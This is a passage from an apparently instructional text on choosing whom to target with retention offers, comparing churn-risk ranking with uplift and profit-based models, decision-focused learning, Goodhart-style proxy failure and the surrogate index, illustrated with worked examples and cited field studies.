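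The risk ranking works in this example only because the riskier group also benefits more. If the offer cut churn among monthly customers by one point instead of three, the risk ranking would be wrong almost every time, however much data the firm collected. The effect comparison would still be right about 63% of the time, and a larger pilot would raise that percentage.

Whether risk is a useful guide depends on how S1 changes with S0. Since U = S0 − S1,

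Cov(S0, U) = Var(S0) − Cov(S0, S1)

This covariance is positive if S1 rises by less than one point on average for each extra point of S0. Riskier customers then tend to benefit more. In the earlier example with groups A to D, the offer harms the riskiest group, so S1 rises by about 1.08 points for each point of S0 and the risk model does damage.

### Decisions need less than estimates

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that a firm can make good decisions with poor estimates of effects. If an offer is worth making whenever it lowers a customer's risk of leaving by more than a threshold δ, the firm only needs to know whether U(x) is above δ. Suppose δ is zero and the offer would lower a customer's risk by 2 points. An estimate of 9 points leads to the right decision, while an estimate of −1 leads to the wrong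 one even though it is closer to the truth.

Analysts usually build effect models to minimise mean squared error, which would favour the estimate of −1. Fernández-Loría and Provost prefer to judge models by regret, the average loss from wrong decisions:

Regret = average of |U(x) − δ| over all customers, counting zero for those decided correctly

An estimation error does no harm if it leaves the decision unchanged, and a wrong decision does little harm if the effect is close to the threshold. With unlimited data, a model that estimated every effect correctly would also make every decision correctly. In practice, a model trained to choose the better option can still do better than one trained to estimate effects, even with a very large dataset. Fernández-Loría and Provost cite work on Spotify playlists in which this happened with more than half a billion observations.

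Their argument also explains how a biased model can beat an unbiased one. Suppose an offer's true effect on a customer is 3 points, and the firm should make the offer if the effect is above 2. An unbiased model with a standard error of 2 points puts the effect below the threshold, and so makes the wrong decision, 31% of the time. A biased model whose estimates average 2.5 points, with a standard error of 0.5, is wrong only 16% of the time. If its estimates averaged 1.5 points instead, it would be wrong 84% of the time, and more data would make it wrong more often. An upward bias wouldn't harm the decision about this customer, but it would lead the firm to make offers to others that weren't worth the cost.

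This makes old campaign records more useful than they appear. Estimates from them are biased because the retention team chose whom to call, but the bias may leave most decisions unchanged. It can even improve decisions if it exaggerates the largest effects most. A firm can't tell from the records alone whether its bias is harmless or helpful in this way. It would have to test the resulting policy in an experiment, which generally takes much less data than training an effect model.

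A firm with a fixed budget needs only a ranking, which a churn score can provide even though it doesn't estimate the effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost consider outcome predictions a reasonable alternative when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the firm uses the predictions only to rank people. If outcomes are much easier to estimate, a moderate correlation may be enough.

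They illustrated this with data from the advertising company Criteo, which had randomly assigned 85% of 13,979,592 users to an advertising campaign. They trained a causal tree on 80% of the users to estimate the advertisement's effect on conversions, such as purchases. They also trained an ordinary decision tree to predict who would convert without the advertisement, using only the users in that 80% who weren't assigned to the campaign, so it had less than a sixth as much data. Among the remaining 20%, selecting users with the ordinary tree worked at least as well as selecting them with the causal tree, whatever the size of the campaign. The features that predicted conversions also predicted the advertisement's effect, and conversions were easier to predict.

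Both models were single trees, so the test doesn't show how a causal forest would have done. Advertising also suits outcome predictions, since few people buy less because they saw an advertisement. Fernández-Loría and Provost warn that outcome models have done poorly in customer retention, where an offer can drive people away, as in Ascarza's 2018 study.

### Simulations of weak features and small pilots

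Real datasets seldom reveal why one model beat another, because nobody knows the true effects. Verhelst, Petit and colleagues (2023), in *Uplift vs. predictive modeling*, therefore simulated customers whose true probabilities they knew. Each customer had 10 independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution. With t = 0 for no offer and t = 1 for an offer, the customer left if

λ_t · x + ε ≥ η_t

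where λ_t is a set of weights on the features, ε is random noise and η_t is a threshold. Larger weights made the features more informative relative to the noise.

The training set had 1,000 customers, of whom only about 40 (4%) got the offer. The risk model was a logistic regression trained on the customers who didn't get it. The effect model was a T-learner made of two logistic regressions, one of which had to estimate ten weights and a constant from the roughly 40 customers who got the offer. The researchers tested both models on 10,000 new customers and repeated the experiment 100 times.

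The risk model chose customers better when the features were weak, meaning that they removed only a small share of the uncertainty about Y(0). The effect model chose better when that share was high. With weak features, every customer's true S0(x) and S1(x) are close to the average, so U(x) barely varies and small errors are enough to scramble the ranking. The Orange Belgium features were very weak, so it isn't surprising that uplift models performed poorly there.

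Verhelst and colleagues chose such a small offer group to give the effect model a high variance. A firm that made the offer to half of its 1,000 pilot customers would have a much better chance of training a useful effect model.

In a second simulation, they trained no models at all. They drew each customer's true probabilities and added noise directly, as if each estimate came from a number of similar past customers:

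Var(Ŝ0) = S0(1 − S0)/n_p

Var(Û) = [S0(1 − S0) + S1(1 − S1)]/n_u

Here n_p is the number of customers used for each risk estimate, and n_u is the number in each of the two groups used for an effect estimate. If S0 and S1 are similar, the effect model needs twice as many customers in each group, or four times as many altogether, to match the risk model's variance. The model with much lower variance made better choices in almost every setting. When the variances were equal, the effect model was preferable.

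Verhelst and colleagues contradict themselves about the case where S1 is close to 0 or 1 and S0 is not. They write that the effect model did consistently better there in their simulations, but in their summary they recommend the risk model, provided its variance is low enough. The algebra supports the summary. If hardly anyone leaves after getting the offer, U(x) is nearly equal to S0(x), so the two rankings agree and the less noisy estimate is better.

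### Reminders about student aid

American students must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural-science organisation ideas42 sent text and email reminders to randomly chosen community college students, while the rest got only the colleges' usual emails. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) analysed the results for more than 53,000 students. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 (6.4 percentage points) and from 38% to 50% in 2018 (12.1 points).

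The researchers then asked which students the university should have chosen in 2017 if it could have reminded only half of them. They trained each model on nine-tenths of the students and used it to make predictions for the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had predictions for everyone. Because the reminders had been assigned at random, they could estimate how many students would have applied under each rule.

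| Rule for choosing half the students | Share of the full benefit kept |
|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Largest effect according to a causal forest | About 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
| Largest effect according to a simple log-odds model | About 75% (95% interval 67% to 84%) |

Choosing the students least likely to apply, the equivalent of calling the customers most likely to leave, did worse than choosing at random. When the university could remind a large share of students, using the same predictions to start with those most likely to apply did better than the causal forest. The best results came from giving priority to students with intermediate probabilities of applying, as the log-odds model did.

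The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Athey and colleagues assumed that a reminder adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of applying:

logit P(Y = 1 | x, t) = α(x) + βt

Here Y = 1 means the student applied in time, and t = 1 means the student got reminders. A random forest trained on students without reminders made the baseline predictions. A logistic regression with only three coefficients then related those predictions and the reminder to the outcome. This allowed a flexible fit for the baseline, which was easy to predict, while only one number, β, had to be estimated for the reminder.

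A constant shift in log-odds changes a probability by an amount that depends on where it starts. If β is 0.5, the reminder multiplies the odds by about 1.65, which raises a probability of 5% to 8.0% (a gain of 3.0 points), 50% to 62.2% (12.2 points) and 95% to 96.9% (1.9 points). A student who has dropped out is unlikely to apply with or without a text message, and one who is nearly certain to apply can't become much more likely to. A reminder is most likely to change what the students in between do. Since only 37% of students applied without a reminder, the half more likely to apply were probably closer to 50% than the other half, which would explain why reversing the risk ranking worked.

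A firm can still be right to target its riskiest customers. Suppose an offer lowers every customer's log-odds of leaving by 0.5. A churn risk of 5% then falls to 3.1%, a risk of 20% to 13.2%, and a risk of 40% to 28.8%. Few customers have a churn risk much above one half, so those near the middle of the probability scale, where the offer reduces risk most, are at the top of the risk list, and ranking by risk is correct. But β has the same sign for everyone, so the model can't represent an offer that retains some customers and drives others away. Athey and colleagues found no evidence that the reminders discouraged any students from applying, whereas the plan recommendations at the South American operator clearly drove customers away.

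The simple model's advantage also depends on how much the effects vary. In simulations based on the same students, it did well when effects differed modestly, and the causal forest did best when the differences were about three times as large as it had originally estimated. With half as many students, the forest did better only when the effects varied very widely. A hybrid model that used both the baseline predictions and the forest's estimates did nearly as well as the better of the two in most cases.

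Better targeting had limited value for the university because the reminders were cheap and apparently harmless, so it could have sent them to everyone. If it had to choose, it might care more about helping students who were unlikely to apply, even if fewer of them responded.

### Calling likely churners

Ranking by risk has also worked in customer retention. Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, in *Target the ego or target the group*, ran a trial with a company that sold television, internet and telephone service to more than a million households. Each month for eight months, they used a churn model to find households likely to leave, then randomly chose which of them to put on the call centre's list. Of the households not put on the list, 17.2% left the company. Being on the list lowered this rate by 1.9 percentage points.

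The comparison covers all 33,312 households on the list and 3,996 left off it, even though the call centre reached only 51% of those it tried to call. If the list had no effect on households that never answered, the reduction among those that answered was about 3.7 points.

The calls were more selective than the churn model. Operators began with a satisfaction survey and made an offer only if the household seemed likely to leave. They offered either a discount of $3 or $7 a month, or a cheaper plan with fewer channels or slower internet. They told the other households why their current contract suited them and ended the call. This screening may have helped the company avoid the harm done by the plan recommendations, which went to customers whether or not they were unhappy.

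In another arm of the trial, the company used telephone records to identify friends of likely churners and put them on the list too. This reduced churn among the likely churners by a further 1.3 points, although calling only their friends had no apparent effect. The estimated value of likely churners to the company rose by 2.1% with calls to them alone and by 6.4% with calls to their friends as well. This complicates effect models too, because the usual definition of U(x) assumes that a customer's decision depends only on whether that customer gets the offer.

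Godinho de Matos and colleagues mention an earlier pay-television study in which contacting the riskiest 30% of subscribers also reduced churn. The most profitable approach was just to send them a satisfaction survey, which cost less than gifts such as film tickets. Both studies show that contacting a high-risk list can be better than contacting nobody. But neither compared likely churners with lower-risk customers, or a risk model with an effect model, so another list of the same length might have done better.

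### Correcting a risk score with a small experiment

A firm with an existing risk model and a small experiment can combine them. Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, use experimental data to adjust the scores instead of training an effect model from nothing. The simplest method sorts the customers in the experiment into ten bands by score, calculates the offer's effect in each band and fits a straight line:

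Û = a + b × score

The experiment has to supply only two numbers, a and b. If b is positive, the customers stay in the same order, but their scores are now in units of effect, so the firm can compare them with the cost of the offer. If b is negative, the riskiest customers benefit least on average, and the firm should stop calling them first.

A straight line can't correct every ranking. Fitted to groups A to D, it would have a slope of about −0.08 and put group C first, even though the offer has no effect there. The firm would avoid losing 200 customers in group A by not calling them, but it would miss the 800 it could save in group B. A more flexible method uses a decision tree to find groups whose scores are misleading and moves each group up or down. The most flexible option is to train an effect model with the risk score as one of its features, but this requires more data.

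Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested these methods in simulated experiments on 128 to 32,768 people, each with 50 yes-or-no features. They assumed that the original model predicted baseline outcomes perfectly and that a feature's influence on the baseline and its influence on the effect had a correlation of 0.5. A causal tree trained without the scores soon beat the uncorrected scores at estimating the size of effects. But it needed at least eight times more data to match them at identifying who would benefit, and over thirty times more to match them at ranking people. The straight-line correction did best in small experiments, and the tree corrections did best in large ones.

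They also returned to the Criteo data, imagining a company with a new product and an experiment of at most 250,000 users. Their starting score predicted which users would visit the website without seeing an advertisement. None of the corrections improved the ranking, and the flexible ones made it worse, because the original order was already very good. Rescaling still improved the estimates of effect size. With 40,000 users in the experiment, it reduced the squared error by about 70% compared with assuming the same effect for everyone, while a causal tree reduced it by nearly 60%. When the researchers replaced the score with a single user feature, a cruder guide, the tree corrections improved the ranking once the experiment was large enough.

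### A rule for choosing

Which model a firm should use depends on how much experimental data it has, how large and varied it expects the effects to be, and whether it knows how they change with risk.

| The firm's situation | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| No experiment, and no idea whether riskier customers benefit more | Make offers at random across all levels of risk before adopting any ranking |
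| No experiment of its own, but trials of similar offers suggest that riskier customers benefit more | Rank by risk, and leave out a random control group to check |
| A small experiment, or small effects | Estimate the effect in a few bands of risk, then use a corrected risk score or a log-odds model |
| A large experiment, with effects that differ by several points or harm some customers | Train an effect model with the risk score among its features |

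The number of customers an experiment needs depends on the differences it has to detect. In the example of monthly and yearly contracts, it took about 50,000 customers to tell apart two groups whose effects differed by one point. Larger differences require far fewer. Suppose a firm divides a pilot of 10,000 customers into five bands of risk and makes the offer to half of each band. At a churn rate of about 10%, the standard error of the effect in each band is 1.3 points, so the firm can just about distinguish two bands whose effects differ by four points. If the offer clearly increases churn among the riskiest customers, the firm should take them off the list, however accurate its churn model is.

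## Moving the target from churn to profit

A prevented cancellation is an intermediate outcome too. It matters to the firm only because the customer keeps paying, and some customers pay much more than others. A firm could stop nearly all churn by giving its service away. To get closer to maximizing profit, it has to count the value of each retained customer and the cost of the offer.

If V(x) is the value of keeping a customer with features x, and every offer costs c, the offer is worth making when

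V(x) × U(x) > c

A $10 offer to a customer worth $200 is profitable only if it cuts the risk of leaving by more than 5 percentage points. For a customer worth $600, the threshold is about 1.7 points.

Suppose the offer in the earlier example costs $10 per customer, and each customer is worth $200 in groups A, B and C and $600 in group D. Making the offer to a whole group of 10,000 then costs $100,000.

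| Group | Churn without the offer (S0) | Customers saved | Value of customers saved | Profit after the cost of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | −200 | −$40,000 | −$140,000 |
| B | 20% | 800 | $160,000 | $60,000 |
| C | 5% | 0 | $0 | −$100,000 |
| D | 10% | 300 | $180,000 | $80,000 |

With 10,000 offers to make, a firm that ranks customers by risk picks group A, one that ranks by the effect on churn picks B, and one that ranks by profit picks D. Group D earns $20,000 more than B, even though the offer saves 500 fewer customers. The firm can also use profit to decide how many offers to make. Offers to B and D together earn $140,000, whereas offers to all 40,000 customers save 900 of them but lose $100,000.

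### Costs and benefits of each outcome

The cost of an offer often depends on what the customer does, because the firm pays for a discount only if the customer takes it. In *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification*, Verhelst and colleagues handle this using a table with one entry for each combination of action and outcome, and the entries can differ between customers. Suppose a call costs f, the discount costs d, and every customer who stays after the call takes the discount.

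| | No offer | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer stays | V | V − d − f |
| Customer leaves | 0 | −f |

Weighting each column by the chances of staying and leaving gives the expected profit of each action:

Without the offer: V(1 − S0)

With the offer: (V − d)(1 − S1) − f

The gain from making the offer, G, is the difference:

G = V × U − d(1 − S1) − f

The firm therefore needs S1 as well as U, because S1 determines how many people collect the discount. Suppose a customer is worth $200, the discount is $10 and a call costs $1. If the offer cuts the customer's risk of leaving from 20% to 12%, the expected gain is $6.20. If it cuts the risk from 50% to 42%, churn falls by the same amount but the expected gain is $9.20, because the customer is less likely to stay and collect the discount.

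In this formula, G is proportional to U if every customer has the same value and the offer is free, so ranking customers by uplift alone gives the same order as ranking them by G. A flat cost per offer would not change that order, but the firm could no longer tell from uplift alone where in the list to stop. Verhelst and colleagues proved that the uplift curve estimates a campaign's profit only under strict conditions on costs and benefits.

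*The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* recommends entering only actual costs and benefits in the table and then subtracting the profit of an explicit alternative, such as running no campaign. An analyst may instead enter −V for a customer who leaves without an offer, because the firm missed a chance to keep V. But the table already has V for a customer who stays, so saving a customer would then appear to gain 2V.

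### Offers that change spending

So far V has been the same with and without the offer. A gift or a discount can also change how much people spend. Let V0 be the value of a customer who stays without the offer, V1 the value of one who stays with it, and ΔV the difference V1 − V0. Before costs, the offer's effect is

V1(1 − S1) − V0(1 − S0) = V0 × U + ΔV(1 − S0) + ΔV × U

The first term is the value of prevented cancellations at the old level of spending. The second is the change in spending among customers who would have stayed anyway, and the third accounts for the two effects occurring together.

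The blog post *Beyond Churn Prediction and Churn Uplift* uses a similar breakdown to compare targets in a simulation of 100,000 customers, some of whom get a $1 gift at random. The gift cuts churn by about 12 percentage points but raises revenue by only $0.63 per customer, so sending it to everyone loses money. The post then tests several rules on a new set of simulated customers.

| Who gets the gift | Result |
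|---|---|
| Customers with above-average predicted churn | Loss of more than $5,000 |
| Top tenth by predicted revenue | Loss |
| Customers with a large estimated fall in churn | Loss of almost $4,000 |
| Customers whose estimated fall in churn, multiplied by revenue, exceeds $1 | Profit |
| Customers whose estimated total gain in revenue exceeds $1 | Profit of more than $2,000, the highest |

The simulation favours revenue in one respect, because it counts only one month and a saved customer is therefore worth one month's payment. Over a longer period, the rule based on churn alone would look better, and the post recommends using a long-run estimate of customer value.

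Different measures of success can also move in opposite directions in a live experiment. *Multi-channel Uplift Policy Learning* (2026) reports a 14-day test on 300,000 items at an online sales platform, which used a new method of allocating marketing money for a random tenth of the items. Orders rose by 3.5% and marketing costs fell by 2.5%, but the total value of sales fell by 2.6%. The profit margin rose by 1.42 percentage points according to the paper's table and 3.26 according to its text. A manager would have kept the new method if the target was profit but dropped it if the target was sales.

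### Building profit into the loss function

A firm can train an ordinary effect model and account for profit afterwards, as in the four-group example. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* (Lemmens and Gupta, 2020) instead builds profit into the training. Its loss function makes the model predict each customer's profit lift, which is the effect of the offer on churn and later payments, minus the offer's cost. The loss function also weights errors according to each customer's expected profit lift. An error of one percentage point in U is worth $2 for a customer in group B and $6 for one in group D, so if the model can't be accurate for everyone, accuracy matters more for group D. The method also determines how many customers to target.

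In two field experiments, this approach produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models. Rotterdam School of Management (2020), where Lemmens worked, quotes the researchers as saying that the improvement cost nothing extra because they kept the same incentive and changed only who received it. They also speculate that one such campaign could raise a firm's overall profits by at least 4%, though the gain would depend heavily on how much churn the firm has and how well its existing campaigns work.

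Weighting doesn't always help. *Beyond Churn Prediction and Churn Uplift* tried giving more weight to customers near the break-even point, where a small error can reverse the decision. The resulting policy was still profitable, but less so than the unweighted one, because uneven weights make the estimates noisier.

### Training on the cost of decisions

Decision-focused learning generalises the idea by training a model to minimise the loss from the decisions that follow its predictions, rather than to predict accurately. Suppose the gain from an offer depends on how many years x a customer has been with the firm, and the analyst wants to predict that gain with a straight line.

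| Years with the firm (x) | True gain | Line fitted by least squares, 6x − 14 | Higher line, 6x − 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$10 | −$8 | −$5 |
| 2 | $2 | −$2 | $1 |
| 3 | $2 | $4 | $7 |
| 4 | $10 | $10 | $13 |

The least-squares line has a mean squared error of 6, compared with 15 for the higher line. But the least-squares line predicts a loss on second-year customers, so the firm leaves them out and earns $12 from one customer of each kind. With the higher line, the firm makes every decision correctly and earns $14. No straight line fits all four gains exactly, and least squares minimizes the squared errors regardless of whether they change the sign of a prediction.

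Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, use the example of a driver choosing between two roads whose costs vary with one feature. Straight lines fitted by least squares follow the costs closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver often takes the slower road. Other lines look nothing like the data and still lead to the right road every time. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore measure a prediction by

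loss = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

where c is the vector of true costs, ĉ the prediction, and w*(·) the decision that would be best for the costs in brackets. For a single retention offer, this loss is the regret of the previous section in dollars: |G| if Ĝ, the predicted gain, has the wrong sign, and zero otherwise.

This loss is hard to minimise directly. Moving a prediction slightly usually changes no decision, so the loss stays flat and gives a training algorithm no direction, and then it jumps when a decision flips. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a convex function that is never smaller than the true loss. In the case of one offer, their formula reduces to

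max(0, |G| − 2 × sign(G) × Ĝ)

The penalty is zero when the prediction has the right sign and is at least half as large as the true gain. In the example, the penalty totals 6 for the least-squares line, all from the second-year customers, and 0 for the higher line.

Elmachtoub and Grigas found that their method's advantage in simulated route-planning problems grew as the true relationship departed further from the model's form. On highly nonlinear data, a linear model trained with their method even beat a random forest. The advantage can disappear when the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that training on decisions discards much of the information in the data, so learning can then be slower than with ordinary prediction. Accuracy and good decisions often go together. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space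 Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that taking the direction that reduces squared error and removing the parts that don't affect the decision gives the direction that improves decisions.

The same reasoning applies to collecting data. Liu recommends gathering more observations where the best decision is in doubt and fewer where it is already clear. Chen, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) do this for marketing experiments, choosing whom to include according to how much profit the firm could lose by misjudging the offer's effect.

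Retention is harder because the formula needs the true gain, G, for each training case, and nobody observes G for an individual customer. A randomised pilot can supply noisy estimates of G that are right on average. In *A predict-and-optimize approach to profit-driven churn prevention*, Gómez-Vargas, Maldonado and Vairetti (2023) instead used ordinary churn labels, individual customer values and an assumed rate at which customers accept the retention offer. Their method had the highest average profit of those they compared across 12 datasets from a Chilean mutual fund company, but the accuracy of that profit figure depends on the assumption about acceptance.

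### Profits that rest on assumed responses

Studies of churn models often calculate profit without any data on how customers respond to an offer. They assume that a fixed share γ of the customers who would have left accept the offer and stay, and that the offer drives nobody away. This is equivalent to setting U = γ × S0.

With the conventional values of $200 for a customer, $10 for the incentive, $1 for the contact and 30% for γ, the formula predicts a gain of $15.80 for each customer in group A. With the group's actual response, the firm would lose $10.80 on each. When V and γ are the same for everyone, the predicted profit always rises with S0, so ranking customers by it is the same as ranking them by risk.

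*Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (Polas, 2026) uses these values with acceptance rates averaging 30%. It compares carefully tuned decision-tree models with newer neural networks pretrained on many synthetic tables. One of these networks, TabPFN-3.5, produced 1.9% more expected profit than the tree models on data from an American carrier and 7.6% more on data from an Iranian one. On Orange's data it produced 14.3% more, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It stayed ahead on all three datasets under 27 combinations of customer value, incentive cost and acceptance rate, although its lead varied widely.

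Polas notes that none of this is "profit measured in a real campaign". The results are good evidence that TabPFN-3.5 finds likely leavers better on these datasets, but they don't show whether calling those customers would be profitable. The study also illustrates the risk of using a model's probabilities, rather than just its rankings, to estimate profit. Another pretrained model, TabICL v2, underestimated churn on the Orange data. Under the same assumptions, a firm that used the model's uncorrected probabilities to decide which calls were worth making would have lost 15.7% of the attainable profit.

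Manzoor, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *e-Profits*, give each customer an individual value:

V = monthly revenue × profit margin / (1 − r)

Here r is the probability that the customer stays for another month, which they estimate from how long past customers stayed. In their example, a customer with monthly revenue of 100, a margin of 30% and r of 0.8 is worth 150. If a model correctly flags this customer as a leaver, the firm's gain is calculated as 150, minus 15 for the offer and 5 for the contact. Every correctly flagged customer therefore counts as saved, as if γ were 100%. Manzoor and colleagues found that, on two datasets, the measure ranked six models differently from the usual accuracy measures. Polas identifies both datasets as fictional teaching material, although Manzoor and colleagues call them real-world.

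*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* used randomised data to estimate responses instead of assuming them. It also set limits, or guardrails, on what the firm could give up to reach its target. In one application, the model chose between two rewards to maximise sales minus reward costs, but total sales could fall by at most 1% compared with giving everyone the larger reward. Such a limit is useful when short-term profit leaves out something the firm cares about.

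The paper's evidence on retention is weaker than it first appears. The improvement from targeting fewer customers was estimated offline from the experiment's records, without running the new policy. The estimated gain over the old policy was 3.4 percentage points by one method and 0.4 by another, and neither matches the paper's stated relative gain of 2.35%. The live test instead concerned the amount people had to spend to earn a reward. Choosing that amount individually raised revenue by 0.36% compared with setting the higher amount for everyone.

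### Customer value is a forecast

A profit target still contains a proxy, because the firm has to forecast customer value. In the formula from *e-Profits*, a customer with a 98% chance of staying each month is worth 50 months of profit, and one with a 99% chance is worth 100, so an error of one percentage point in the monthly retention rate can double or halve the estimate. A group's average value may also overstate the value of the customers an offer saves, since someone who stays only for a discount may leave when it ends.

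These errors can change which customers the firm chooses. Group D is more profitable than group B only if D's customers are worth more than $533 each. If the firm forecasts $600 and the true figure is $500, it will choose D and earn $50,000, when B would have earned more.

Multiplying by value also magnifies the noise in the estimated effects. Suppose the firm runs the pilot described earlier, with 1,000 customers from each group. About 96% of the time, it will correctly find that the offer saves more people in B than in D. But even if it knows every customer's value exactly, about 43% of the time it will wrongly estimate that B is more profitable than D. That mistake costs only $20,000, whereas choosing A instead of B costs $200,000. Most of the gain in this example comes from estimating the effect on churn. Customer values would matter more if they differed by a factor of twenty instead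 of three.

Ranking customers on churn alone doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats them all as equally valuable, which is usually a worse estimate than a rough forecast. A sensible compromise is to recalculate the list under several plausible values, as Polas did with the 27 combinations, and see which customers stay on it. The firm needs better evidence about the value of those who drop off when the forecast changes slightly, but it may have to wait years to learn how long the customers it saved went on paying.

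## Using an early or intermediate outcome in place of the final one

A firm that can't wait years to learn how long its customers stay has to judge its offers by an earlier outcome, such as whether customers start a free trial or use the product regularly for a month. These intermediate outcomes also tend to be more common and less noisy than the final one. Developers of AI systems sometimes reward intermediate steps for similar reasons.

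Some final outcomes are so rare that a model can hardly learn from them. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues studied 58 display-advertising campaigns. In almost half of them, fewer than one advertisement in a million led to a purchase. Such a campaign would have to show more than 100 million advertisements to collect 100 purchases for training.

### More trials, fewer customers

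Suppose a software firm tests two versions of its sales page on 20,000 randomly chosen visitors each. Visitors can start a free trial, and some pay when it ends.

| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Trials | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of trial users who pay | 10% | 6% |
| Paying customers | 100 | 90 |

If the firm's target is trials, it will choose page B, which has 50% more of them, even though page A brings in more customers. Page B would bring in more customers than page A only if more than 6.7% of its trial users paid.

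If page B had only attracted 500 extra people with little interest in paying, the firm would still have at least 100 customers. It has 90, so page B must also have lost at least ten people who would have paid after seeing page A, perhaps because page B leaves out an explanation they needed.

The firm could easily miss this, because trials give a much clearer result than payments. If the table shows the pages' true rates, page B would get more trials in practically every repeat of the test, since the gap of 500 is about ten times its standard error. Choosing by trials would therefore almost always pick the wrong page. The gap of ten customers is smaller than its standard error of about 14, so counting customers would wrongly put page B ahead in about 23% of repeats. Reducing that to 5% would take about 100,000 visitors per page. As with risk models and effect models, the firm has to choose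 between a biased measure and a noisy one.

### Paths from the action to the goal

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which quantities affect which others. If a firm only makes its sales page load faster, the diagram might be

page → trial → payment

An intermediate outcome is a safe guide to whether an action helps if every path from the action to the goal passes through it, and if more of it never harms the goal. A faster page that produces more trials can't then reduce payments. The trial count may still exaggerate the benefit, because the extra trial users may be less interested in paying. Page B has a second, parallel path:

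page → understanding of the product → payment

The trial count leaves out whatever happens along this path.

Whether a proxy is safe to use can depend on the decision. In the blog post *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth explains parallel paths with the old story of Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In his simplified diagram, the value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. Extra machines affect this value only by increasing the number, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to order. It is a misleading guide to the shape of the mould, which affects size as well as number. A smaller mould makes more nails but smaller ones, so the number can rise while the value falls.

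Wentworth argues that a proxy close to the goal will often work at first. If a factory starts with a mould of random size, the mould is as likely to be too big as too small, so shrinking it may improve both the number and the size of the nails. The proxy can fail once managers have made all the easy improvements, because the factory is then at a Pareto optimum, where improving one quantity always makes another worse. (Wentworth writes that it would harm all the others, but the definition implies only that it harms at least one.) Even then, making more nails may help if the factory was making too few.

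In an example adapted from the comments on the post, a firm wants to maximise x + y but can easily measure only x, and limited resources mean that x² + y² can't exceed 2. The firm starts with x = 0.2 and y = 1.4, for a total of 1.6. If it raises x to 1, y has to fall to 1, but the total rises to 2. If it then raises x to 1.4, y falls to 0.2 and the total drops back to 1.6.

Trials may be a reasonable target for a new firm's first sales page, because the page probably has faults and fixing them would improve every outcome. A team that has refined its page for years should be more suspicious of a 50% jump in trials.

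### The surrogate index

Statisticians use the word surrogate for an early outcome that stands in for a later one when they judge an action's effect. Let t equal 1 for people who get the action and 0 for everyone else. Let M be their early outcomes, x their features and Y the final outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate:

P(Y | M, x, t) = P(Y | M, x)

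This condition means that if we know someone's early outcomes and features, also knowing whether they got the action doesn't help us predict their final outcome. The two sales pages don't meet the condition, because 10% of trial users pay after seeing page A and only 6% after seeing page B.

A parallel path usually breaks Prentice's condition. So does a hidden cause of both the surrogate and the final outcome (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025, *The Surrogate Index*). For example, keen customers log in often and tend to renew. If a firm sends emails that get less keen customers to log in often too, then among frequent users, those who got emails will be less keen on average, and less likely to renew, than those who didn't. The condition then fails even if the emails affect renewals only through logins.

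Athey and colleagues combine several early outcomes into a single prediction, which they call the surrogate index. It requires two datasets. The first contains the early and final outcomes of past customers, from which an analyst estimates

h(M, x) = average Y among past customers with early outcomes M and features x

The second comes from an experiment whose final outcomes haven't arrived yet. The analyst calculates h for everyone in it and takes the difference:

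Estimated effect on Y = average h with the action − average h without it

This formula assumes that the two groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures. If h is linear, the result can be found by multiplying the action's effect on each early outcome by that outcome's coefficient in h and adding the products.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The firm must assign the action at random or based only on recorded features. Prentice's condition must hold. The relationship between early and final outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the historical data, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

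Suppose the software firm also records which trial users are active in their first week. In the past, 18% of active users and 2% of inactive ones went on to pay.

| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Active trial users | 500 | 375 |
| Inactive trial users | 500 | 1,125 |
| Predicted customers | 90 + 10 = 100 | 67.5 + 22.5 = 90 |

The index correctly favours page A within a week or so. It is less noisy than a count of payments because it replaces each user's actual decision with an average from past data. If the firm repeated the test, it would choose the wrong page about 3% of the time using the index, compared with 23% using payments. But this advantage depends on the rates of 18% and 2% being right for both pages. If page B made active users less likely to pay, the index would not reflect that.

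Using more than one early outcome also gives some protection against actions that raise only one of them. Athey and colleagues give the example of a firm whose past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked on them often bought something. A new clickbait advertisement might get many clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index that combines clicks with time spent on the website would probably be less misleading than clicks alone.

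Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which researchers had evaluated in a randomised trial in the late 1980s. Over nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey's team built their index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites, then checked how soon it could have predicted the Riverside result.

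| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

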